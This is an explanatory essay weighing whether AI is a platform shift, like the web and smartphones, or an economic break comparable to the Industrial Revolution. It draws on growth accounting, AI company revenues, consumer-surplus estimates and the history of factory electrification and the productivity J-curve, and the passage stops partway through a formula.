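# Is AI a platform shift or an economic and social discontinuity?

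## The question, the positions and the economic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or recognising what is in a picture. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, hundreds of millions of people have started using such software, and economists, investors and AI researchers have argued about how large its effects will be. Almost all of them think AI is important, but they disagree about what to compare it with. One comparison is with the web and the smartphone, which transformed the technology industry while the economy as a whole kept growing at about the same pace. Another is with the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century, moved most people in the countries it reached out of farming, and started a rise in incomes that has continued ever since.

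Benedict Evans, an independent analyst, said on Lenny's Podcast that AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones and "only as big" (*A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. By AGI, he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He made the comparison in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published.

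The disagreement between Evans and Hassabis is harder to define than it looks. Evans also thinks AI will "change absolutely everything", and in the same podcast interview he says it is unproductive to ask whether it is 20% or 100% bigger than the internet. Hassabis says the impact will be ten times as large but does not specify what he is measuring, which could be income, life expectancy or the way people spend their days. Economics has measures for at least some of these.

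The AI under debate is already very capable. At the end of 2026, AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026). More than a billion people use AI. It does worse on work that is hard to check. When agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers, according to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

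### How economists measure a change

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. It includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Economists remove inflation to get real GDP and divide by the population to get GDP per person, the usual measure of living standards. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by close to 2% a year, on average, for about a century and a half, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. Electricity, the car, the computer and the internet all arrived during that period, and none of them moved the country off this trend for long. If AI did, its effect on growth would be more lasting than theirs.

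Consumer surplus is the value that users receive beyond what they pay, and it can be large even when measured growth is small. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for it, according to *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026), a slide presentation updated twice a year. The value that the other 95% get from it barely registers in GDP.

Labour productivity is the value of output per hour worked. GDP per person can rise because people work more hours, but over the long run nearly all of the increase comes from producing more per hour. Lee and Thompson (2026) note in *The five most important debates in AI right now* that engineers at Anthropic each contribute at least eight times as much code as they did in early 2025. This does not measure labour productivity, because code is closer to an input than to a final product. Productivity rises eightfold only if the firm produces eight times as much value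 per hour.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like. Economists cannot observe it directly. They work it out by subtraction:

growth in TFP = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year when capital grows by 4% and hours worked by 1%. Capital earns about a third of national income and labour about two thirds, so capital accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the growth and hours for 0.7. The remaining point is growth in TFP, which includes better technology and management as well as any errors in the other numbers. Labour productivity rose by 2% that year (3 minus 1), half from TFP growth and half from an increase in capital per hour worked.

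The distinction matters for AI because of the money going into data centres. Evans puts the capital spending that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned for 2026 at about $700 billion. Investment on that scale can raise labour productivity without raising TFP, because each worker has more machinery to use. Productivity growth of this kind continues only while a country adds machinery faster than it adds workers. A rise in TFP lets the country produce more with the machinery and workers it already has.

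A change in the level of output differs from a change in its growth rate, and much of the argument about AI depends on which one people mean. Without AI, an economy with an output of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 122 after ten years and 269 after fifty. If AI makes the whole economy 10% more productive, phased in evenly over the first decade, and growth then returns to 2%, output reaches 134 after ten years and 296 after fifty. The economy is permanently 10% larger than it would have been without AI. If AI instead raises the growth rate to 3% permanently, output is again 134 after ten years but 438 after fifty.

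So even with a decade of accurate statistics, we might be unable to distinguish a one-off gain from a lasting acceleration. Explosive growth would be easier to spot. In growth models, the term means that the growth rate keeps rising, but people also use it loosely for output growing by tens of per cent a year. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in under three years and grows almost fourteenfold in ten.

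### Six positions

Views on AI's effects fall roughly into six positions, though the borders are soft and some people straddle them.

The most sceptical view is that AI will matter less than the smartphone did. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron argued in early 2025 that there was no AI revolution. Some of the better support for this view comes from Evans, who himself thinks AI is a platform shift, a change in the base on which software is built and sold. If people use a product only a couple of times a week and can think of nothing to do with it on an average day, "it hasn't changed their life", Evans wrote in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

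The next position up is that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The label doesn't reliably identify who holds this position. Hassabis applies it to AI. Evans also does so in his slides, although The Knowledge Project's *Why AI Isn't What You Think* summarises his view as AI "isn't the new electricity". People who hold this as a distinct position do compare AI to electricity. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity, the car and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) thought that much of the evidence fitted this position, citing average American GDP growth and unemployment below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

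By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, were calling advanced AI "transformative" and asking for dramatic institutional change. They still hold that people and organisations, more than the technology, will determine the pace. This puts them in a fourth position, which differs from their earlier one mostly in how much they expect to change in the end.

Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution has become respectable among economists. In July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a joint statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released as *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 people signed it at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and Axios (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories within the week. They wrote that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this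 "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time.

The Decoder (2026) summarised the statement as three claims, and only the last, that economists, policymakers and technology leaders need to act now, comes without a "may" or a "could". A signature therefore shows that someone takes the possibility seriously, not that they forecast it. Korinek comes closer to a forecast. He told reporters that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years* (2026).

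Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, is at the far end of the range of positions. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026), Kokotajlo's baseline is an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning rapid AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Mowshowitz also takes this possibility seriously, but thinks forecasters have lately moved their dates too far and tells readers to be prepared for things to look mostly normal in 2029.

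| Position | What its holders expect | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a platform shift | AI turns out to be a costly set of features, and the technology industry keeps its present shape | Ed Zitron (in 2025) |
| A platform shift | AI becomes the new base for software and reorders the technology industry, as the web and smartphones did | Benedict Evans |
| A general-purpose technology | AI spreads through most of the economy over decades, as electricity did | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (in 2025) |
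| Transformative but paced by institutions | AI changes society deeply, at the speed at which organisations and laws can change | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (in 2026) |
| Comparable to the Industrial Revolution within a decade or two | A century's worth of economic change, or more, arrives within one working life | Demis Hassabis; Anton Korinek (as a serious possibility) |
| Explosive growth | Output grows by tens of per cent a year once AI improves itself | Daniel Kokotajlo (for the intelligence explosion that would set it off) |

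### Ability, use and effect

The table ranks the positions on a single scale from small to large, but each one combines separate views on how capable AI will become, how fast it will spread, and how its spread will affect output and society. A person can be bold on one of these and cautious on the others.

Forecasts of AI capability have been getting bolder. Hassabis said earlier in 2026 that AGI was three to five years away; by October he expected it within two to three, as Mint reported in *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (2026). According to Thompson, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successors by 2028. Kapoor and colleagues also expect quick progress, but doubt that it will carry over evenly to all tasks. They see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can check, where AI improves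 fastest, and open-ended ones. Evans does not forecast the limits of AI capability, and advises companies to "presume radical uncertainty".

The evidence on how widely people use AI is mixed. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by the spring of 2026, but at least 80% of its users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans describes consumer use as "a mile wide and an inch deep". Companies also move slowly. Evans says a large firm typically takes about 18 months to buy a new piece of business software, and he guesses that replacing everything such firms run on will take three to ten years. He grants that AI differs from earlier technologies in one way, which is that people can use it on phones and computers they already own, so they don't have to wait for a new machine to get cheap. That explains how ChatGPT gained users so quickly, but it does less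 to explain why a law firm would reorganise itself around AI.

Even wide and heavy use of AI may not produce the effect people expect. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. However much laboratories used AI, patients would see little benefit until trials became faster. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a reason to work on the trials. Someone who expects superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would answer that it will find ways around such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues complain that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption.

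AI could also have a large effect on society without a large effect on output, or the reverse. GDP could keep growing at 2% a year while AI took over most of the work in a few large professions and left the people in them to find other ways of earning a living. It could also grow much faster while most people stayed in recognisable jobs, if AI mainly made them better at those jobs. Someone looking only at the growth figures would miss the upheaval in the first case and might well overestimate it in the second.

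## What a platform shift is, and the case that AI is one

In computing, a platform is a base on which other people build and sell software, such as Windows or the iPhone with its App Store. Evans counts a shift to a new platform every 10 to 15 years, from mainframes to personal computers (PCs), the web, smartphones and now generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

During a platform shift, innovation, investment and new companies move to the new platform. The old one usually survives, as Wilson (2026) noted after hearing Evans's talk, but few people start companies on it. Firms that controlled access to customers lose that control to new gatekeepers. Windows ran on nearly every computer sold in the 1990s, but on only a minority of devices sold once people bought more phones than PCs. Companies outside the technology industry have to work out whether the new platform is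 a tool, a source of revenue or a threat to their existence. The web was mostly a tool for supermarkets, but it wrecked the CD business.

Evans bases a forecast on this pattern. In *Benedict Evans*, Farnam Street's transcript of his interview with Shane Parrish, his base case is that people will build everything new around AI for 10 or 15 years, and then something else will come along. He says that "in 10 years' time, it'll just be software", and expects its effects on jobs and productivity to resemble those of the earlier shifts.

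### What the earlier shifts changed and left alone

Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, dates the era of mainframes, which are large central computers, from the 1960s, when companies began to use them for payroll, accounts and bookings. Mainframes changed back-office work and made IBM the most powerful company in computing. Most office workers never used one and still typed letters and did sums by hand.

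PCs put a computer on the desk, and Microsoft replaced IBM as the gatekeeper. Wilson retells Evans's example of VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, which cost about $10,000 in today's money and cut a week of calculation on paper to minutes. Accountants found it transformative, but lawyers, who rarely build financial models, had little use for it. Accountancy survived, though accountants stopped spending their days on arithmetic.

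The web took away the cost of physical distribution, which had protected newspapers, record companies and shops from competition. It also let software companies sell programs that run in a browser, and Evans says a typical large American firm now uses 400 to 500 of them. Yet three decades later, only about 30% of American retail sales are online, even excluding petrol and groceries.

Smartphones made Apple and Google the gatekeepers and brought billions of people online. Their effect on other industries was uneven. As Evans puts it, software sometimes eats the world "and sometimes it only nibbles". Uber took much of the taxi trade in New York, while Airbnb grew large without doing comparable damage to hotels.

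American growth stayed near its 2% trend through all four shifts, so if AI belongs on this list, the reasonable forecast is that growth will stay near 2%. But four cases are a small sample, and Evans picked them with hindsight, leaving out cloud computing even though it revived Microsoft's business. The forecast also depends on AI resembling the other four in the ways that limited their effects.

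Evans gives four reasons for thinking AI resembles earlier platform shifts. AI reaches people as software. The models are becoming interchangeable, so the money will go to whoever builds the products and controls distribution. Companies mostly use AI to add features to work they already do. People also thought earlier shifts were unprecedented.

### Selling software or selling work

Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, expects AI to bring more software rather than do away with most of it, even though anyone can now ask a model to build a tool or do a task directly. His reasons concern how companies work. A good divorce lawyer thinks about clients, and rarely about what legal software ought to do. Many tasks worth automating also cross several departments, so an employee with a better way to handle invoices can't change how everyone else handles them. Once many people repeat a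 task and money depends on it, the company buys a product because it wants security, an audit trail and somebody accountable.

The main objection is that companies can sell finished work done by AI agents, which customers can pay for from their wage budgets. Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 1* describes moving a program from one system to another with about $165,000 of Claude use, a job that would otherwise have taken three years of top-level work. If the engineer would have cost $400,000 a year, the customer saved more than $1 million. A customer in that position would compare the bill with the engineer's pay rather than the price of a software licence.

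The pool of wages is also far larger than the AI market. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts the whole generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year, or about one-thousandth of the world economy. Wages make up more than half of the world economy, so the market could grow several hundredfold before there were no wages left to replace. Companies paid for earlier platforms from their equipment and software budgets, so none of those platforms had a ceiling that high.

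AI companies would probably collect only part of that money. The wage a customer saves is the most they can charge, and competition between them usually pushes the price well below it. Mowshowitz quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks prices stay low because three roughly equal laboratories are competing away each other's margins.

Steam power is a useful precedent for AI. By 1900, on Evans's rough figures, Britain's steam engines did as much work as about five times its population could. Nobody paid the makers five times the country's wages, because competing firms could build engines for far less. But steam is the technology most people associate with the Industrial Revolution, so low prices for AI work would limit AI companies' revenue without limiting AI's effect on the economy.

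### Interchangeable models

Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, argues that AI models are becoming commodities, products so alike that buyers choose on price. About half a dozen organisations sell leading models of roughly equal ability, and they overtake each other every few weeks. None of them has a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Windows had one, because developers had to write for the system that had the users, and users had to buy the system that had the programs. By contrast, someone using an app built on an AI model doesn't know or care whose model it is.

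If that continues, the companies that make models may end up like mobile phone networks, which carry vastly more data than they did in 2010, while other companies built the services people use on their phones and made most of the new money. Even if high costs drive all but a few model makers out of business, those few could have little power over anyone else. Evans's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company with a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips, which has almost no say over what people do with them. On this account, AI changes what software is built on, but no company gains the position Microsoft once had.

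Market data from autumn 2026 give the argument some support. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that prices had fallen by 41% while use of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies meter AI, had risen by 50%. If both figures cover the same customers and period, total spending fell by about 11% (0.59 × 1.5 = 0.885). OpenAI had cut the price of one model, Luna, by more than 80%. Tunguz also found that the most advanced models' share of token use had fallen from 53% in August to the mid-40s.

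*Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), a report by the investment research firm Morningstar, accepts that models are converging, that the price of a given level of ability has collapsed and that customers can switch easily. It still expects the leading laboratories to earn good profits. It distinguishes training a model, which is like building a factory, from inference, which means running the model for customers. Morningstar puts the gross margin on inference at around 80% for the most advanced models, so about 80 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after the cost of running them. As customers use the models more, the fixed cost of training should be spread over more sales.

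Morningstar also argues that customers keep paying extra for the best model available, and that the laboratories improve their products faster by learning from how people use them. Evans allows that one company could gain a lead that others couldn't close if its model kept learning from its users or if it had exclusive access to valuable data.

Anthropic's accounts do not settle the dispute. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). In the third quarter, its other spending exceeded whatever it earned on inference.

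The commodity argument is about who profits from AI and has little bearing on how much AI changes the economy and society. Electricity is a commodity too, and it changed both greatly. If several companies sell nearly identical models at falling prices, AI should spread faster and into less profitable uses than it would under a monopoly. Someone could accept everything Evans says about OpenAI's weak position and still expect an economic discontinuity.

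### New features for old work

Evans describes three stages in how companies take up a technology. They first absorb it by doing existing tasks better, then innovate with products it makes possible. Finally, some disrupt their industry by changing what customers expect from it. Barcodes went through these stages. American grocers adopted them from 1974 to save labour in stock-taking. Automated stock control then allowed the average supermarket to carry about five times as many products, and shops and suppliers reorganised deliveries around it.

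Most uses of generative AI are still at the first stage. Companies use it to write code and marketing copy and to answer customers' questions, and in late 2025 Evans guessed that automating the obvious tasks alone would take another 20 years. But bigger technologies also began this way. Factory owners, for example, first used electric motors to do what steam engines had done. The stage companies have reached is evidence about timing, but little evidence about how far they will eventually go.

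Programming has already changed more than other kinds of work. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. A tool that writes that much of the code is hard to describe as a feature, though other firms are probably some way behind Anthropic, which is an AI company using its own product.

How automation affects an occupation depends on how much of the job is a single task. After Otis introduced an automatic lift in 1950, buttons replaced lift attendants. Accountants kept their profession but did different work. Evans does not know which outcome to expect for the Philippine outsourcing industry. That industry employs about two million people and produces 8% of the country's GDP, so a platform shift could be a catastrophe for one country even if its effect on the world economy is ordinary.

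### Nobody knows the ceiling

Excitement about a technology is poor evidence of how much it will change. IBM advertised an electronic calculator in the 1950s as the equivalent of 150 engineers, and a 1955 US government report discussed the coming age of automation. Economic growth continued much as before. Anyone who says AI is different has to give a reason that people could not have given about the mainframe.

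Evans himself points out a difference between AI and earlier platforms. With PCs, the web and smartphones, engineers knew the physical limits on what could happen in the next year, such as roughly how fast the next chips would be and how much data a phone network could carry. With large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, nobody knows how much better they could get, because nobody has a good theory of why they work as well as they do. His November 2025 slides show generative AI in the row of platforms with a question mark over it, and he grants that it could be something more fundamental.

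This caveat weakens his case considerably. Earlier platforms could automate only what a programmer could describe in logical steps, which limited how much of the economy could move onto them. AI does not have that restriction, and its limits are unknown. The history of platform shifts can still help predict how quickly companies will absorb AI, but not how much AI will eventually be able to do.

In those slides, Evans quoted Hassabis as saying that AGI needed several further breakthroughs. Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did then.

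### Revenue and capital spending

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to You and Bye. A run rate extends recent revenue to a full year. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, You and Bye think the two companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster.

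Anthropic's quarterly accounts are firmer evidence, and they show growth slowing. Revenue was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so it grew by about 150% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, stressed the slowdown and the return to an operating loss. But third-quarter revenue alone was more than three times the $4.59 billion that Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives for the whole of 2025. The company's $104 billion net loss for the nine months is a poor measure of the business, because most of it came from accounting changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

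Future revenue growth could help show whether AI is a platform shift or something larger. You and Bye calculate, "very naively" as they put it, that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. They don't forecast this, but argue that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy, and that each year of tripling makes the platform view harder to defend. If AI is a platform shift, growth should slow towards the 20% to 30% a year of mature technology companies. Anthropic's third quarter could be the start of that slowdown, or a pause before AI takes on another kind of work as it took on programming.

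Companies are spending much more to build AI than they earn from it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $208.7 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Westenberg, *Is Compute the New Oil?*, 2026). That is more than You and Bye estimate the whole generative AI market earns in a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since some of the data centres serve ordinary cloud customers or improve the companies' own advertising, and all of them should last for years. Evans compares the more than $700 billion planned for the year with about $300 billion a year in telecommunications and $1 trillion in oil and gas.

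Some businesses use AI much more heavily than consumers do. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each spent at least $10 million with it in the year to September 2026. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers it had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

### What free users gain

Revenue leaves out consumer surplus. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a subscriber would pay up to $50, that person's consumer surplus is $30 a month. If the product is free, the whole $50 is surplus.

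Economists normally estimate surplus from a demand curve, which shows how many people buy at each price. Free products have no such data, so researchers generate it by experiment. They ask each participant to choose between keeping a product for a month and giving it up for a sum of money, which varies from person to person. The shares who accept $10, $50 or $100 give points on the demand curve. In the more careful experiments, researchers pay some of the participants and make sure they stop using the product, so that people have a reason to answer honestly.

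The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used choices of this kind to estimate in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans a surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. The average user wanted $98 to go without it for a month, and Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied that by about 82 million users and twelve months. The total is about a third of 1% of American GDP and several times what AI companies earned from American users that year.

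The estimate is rough because a few people who demand very large sums can pull up the average, and people generally ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Few ChatGPT users pay for it, but that doesn't contradict the estimate, because a subscription buys only the improvement over the free version.

Much of this surplus may be permanent. Information Age's *What if AI is not the new oil?* predicts that ordinary AI use will stay free, like most online news, while a few industries pay heavily for the best service, as finance does for Bloomberg's $30,000-a-year terminals. A large surplus with modest revenue fits the platform view well, since search engines and online maps also gave people far more value than they charged for, during decades when economic growth stayed ordinary.

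### The case for something smaller

People who think AI will matter less than the smartphone point to disappointing results inside companies. The best-known figure is that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots fail, which CFA UK's *Autumn update on AI* (2025) repeated from a report by MIT researchers. In the first half of 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences.

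Most people misread the 95% figure, which includes organisations that never tried the tools. About 60% of the organisations had looked into AI tools built for their particular business, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. So about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. The sample was also small, the managers who attend such conferences are not typical, and the research predates the AI agents that drove most of the revenue growth of 2026.

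A December 2025 survey of American chief financial officers, by Baslandze and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, is better evidence of modest returns. In Evans's chart of the results, the finance chiefs put AI's effect on productivity, decisions, customer service, costs and new revenue at no more than a few per cent each. These are their own estimates, and some of them had approved the spending they were judging. Evans adds that the uses easiest to introduce are the hardest to measure, so a firm's accounts may miss some of the gain.

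He thinks failed pilots are normal for any new technology, because they usually result from old systems, scattered data and security rules. After more than a decade of cloud computing, companies had moved only about 30% of their computing work to it. Businesses that increase their spending on Anthropic ninefold in a year presumably get some benefit from it, although some of that money pays for experiments they will later drop.

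The charge that AI is a bubble is separate and has more evidence behind it. Evans described in late 2025 how Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, invested in OpenAI, which used the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Such sales look like outside demand, but they last only as long as the investment does.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments, and warns that demand for Anthropic's programming tools may be close to saturation. The company's spending on computing is still growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

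For now the industry has too little capacity. Westenberg reports that Amazon's price for renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, rose from $5.19 an hour in August 2026 to $5.97 in October. Old chips normally get cheaper, and in a glut they would do so quickly. The shortage could ease within a year or two, as companies finish the data centres they are now building.

A crash would ruin investors, but it wouldn't show that the technology was unimportant. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* points out that the more useful a technology is, the more competitors it attracts, until they build too much and prices collapse. The railway boom of the late nineteenth century ended that way, with failed companies and cheap fares. If AI followed the same course, Anthropic might have to sell itself to a larger company, and its customers would pay less for the same models.

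## General-purpose technologies and why their gains come late

Railways ruined many of their investors, yet they appear on most economists' lists of general-purpose technologies. The usual test for such a technology comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, apply it to AI. The technology has to spread to most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use it. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the letters in ChatGPT.)

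The third criterion explains why the gains can last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the light bulb raised productivity growth only until everybody had one. The electric motor saved some fuel, but the larger gain came from the new kinds of factory that engineers designed around it.

A platform shift is a change within the technology industry, whereas a general-purpose technology changes how other industries work. Electricity was a general-purpose technology but not a platform shift, because it was never a base for selling software. A technology can be both, but even if Evans is right that AI is the next platform, we could not infer much from that about its effect on farms or hospitals.

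Smartphones are a borderline general-purpose technology. Nearly every adult in a rich country has one, and they improved quickly for about a decade. They made new businesses such as Uber possible, but mostly in consumer services. Most factories and offices didn't reorganise their work around the phone. The web fits the description better, since it reached almost every industry and changed how firms sell, buy and communicate. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the internet as an example.

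In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright doubt that all the entries on the growing lists of general-purpose technologies were separate revolutions, and suggest that some are branches of a deeper breakthrough. The smartphone and the web look like branches of computing. AI could be one as well, in which case some of its gains may only continue those that computers were already producing.

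In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) tested generative AI against all three criteria. Estimates of how far it has spread vary by survey. The US Census Bureau, using a representative sample of firms, found that about 17% used some form of AI in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents are mostly large corporations, had reported 88% a few months earlier. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily.

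Improvement is easier to establish. A $349 graphics chip in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 one in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, nearly sixty times as much per dollar. Further invention has come fastest in software. ChatGPT, for example, added a chat window to models that people had previously needed code or a specialist website to use. There is less evidence of further invention outside software. Earlier kinds of AI caught on mainly in firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganise, and Baily and colleagues think it is an open question whether other firms will make the changes that generative AI needs.

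### How factories took up the electric motor

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work called for. The whole network turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

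Factories began using electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. At first the motor usually just replaced the steam engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor did not change.

Later, owners split the long shafts into short ones, each with its own motor and driving a group of related machines, so one group could stop while the others ran. Finally, every machine got its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive, and the shafts disappeared. Buildings no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead, so firms could put up light, single-storey plants. They could also place machines in the order materials moved through the factory and alter one department without shutting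 down the rest.

Electrifying factories took more than forty years. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900 and reached half only about two decades later, according to David (1990), which made electrification economists' standard example of delay. By 1929 the figure was 78%. According to Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. It rose by 72% in the 1920s.

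David and Wright found that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few unusually successful industries can't account for the surge.

The delay was mostly financial. Factories built for steam still worked, and it rarely paid to replace one just to get a better layout. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and in the 1920s investment boomed and firms were building new plants anyway.

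Other conditions also contributed to the American gains from electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. That gave employers a strong reason to save labour. American high schools were also producing workers who could learn a succession of new routines. Britain electrified its factories later but quickly, and had caught up with the United States by the end of the 1930s. Yet its manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to only 1.9% in 1924–37. The motors were much the same in both countries, so most of the difference in productivity growth must have come from the conditions in which they were used.

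### Solow's remark

Robert Solow, the economist who devised the subtraction behind TFP, wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. During the later period, computers became far cheaper and spread through offices.

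*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews explanations for the paradox, one of which is that computers still made up only a small share of the economy's capital. David and Wright cite estimates that support this. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By David and Wright's comparison, the economy of the late 1980s was about as far along in adopting computers as American factories had been in adopting electricity at the start of the century.

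American productivity growth eventually picked up, with output per hour rising by nearly 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, roughly double the rate of the previous two decades. Most economists attribute much of the increase to information technology. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published a brief likening AI today to the internet of the early and mid-1990s, just before that upturn, Fortune (2026) reported.

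The productivity surge from computers and the internet lasted about a decade, which makes the comparison less encouraging. Labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6% since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the American technology policy institute ITIF. These technologies seem to have made the economy permanently larger without permanently raising its growth rate.

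### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that measurement error explains part of the delay and part of the later surge. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and often rewrite its software. This work is an investment that costs money now and pays off later, but much of it never appears as an asset in the firm's accounts. National statistics miss much of it too, so the firm appears to produce less with the same number of workers.

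Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 of goods a year. For two years it moves ten of them from production to reorganising the business around AI. Assume their work is worth the output the firm gives up. By the end, the firm has $2 million of new know-how that doesn't appear on its balance sheet. From the third year, all 100 employees are back in production, and the know-how adds $400,000 a year to output, a return of 20%.

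| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $10.4m | none | 104 | 100 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, then jumps by almost 16% in a single year to above its starting point, roughly tracing a J on a graph. True productivity, which counts the know-how first as output and later as capital, doesn't change. The J-curve therefore predicts that the official figures will be too low for a while and then too high, not that AI will raise productivity. Any real improvement comes on top of this measurement error.

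For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error in any one year:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = unrecorded investment per dollar of recorded investment × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

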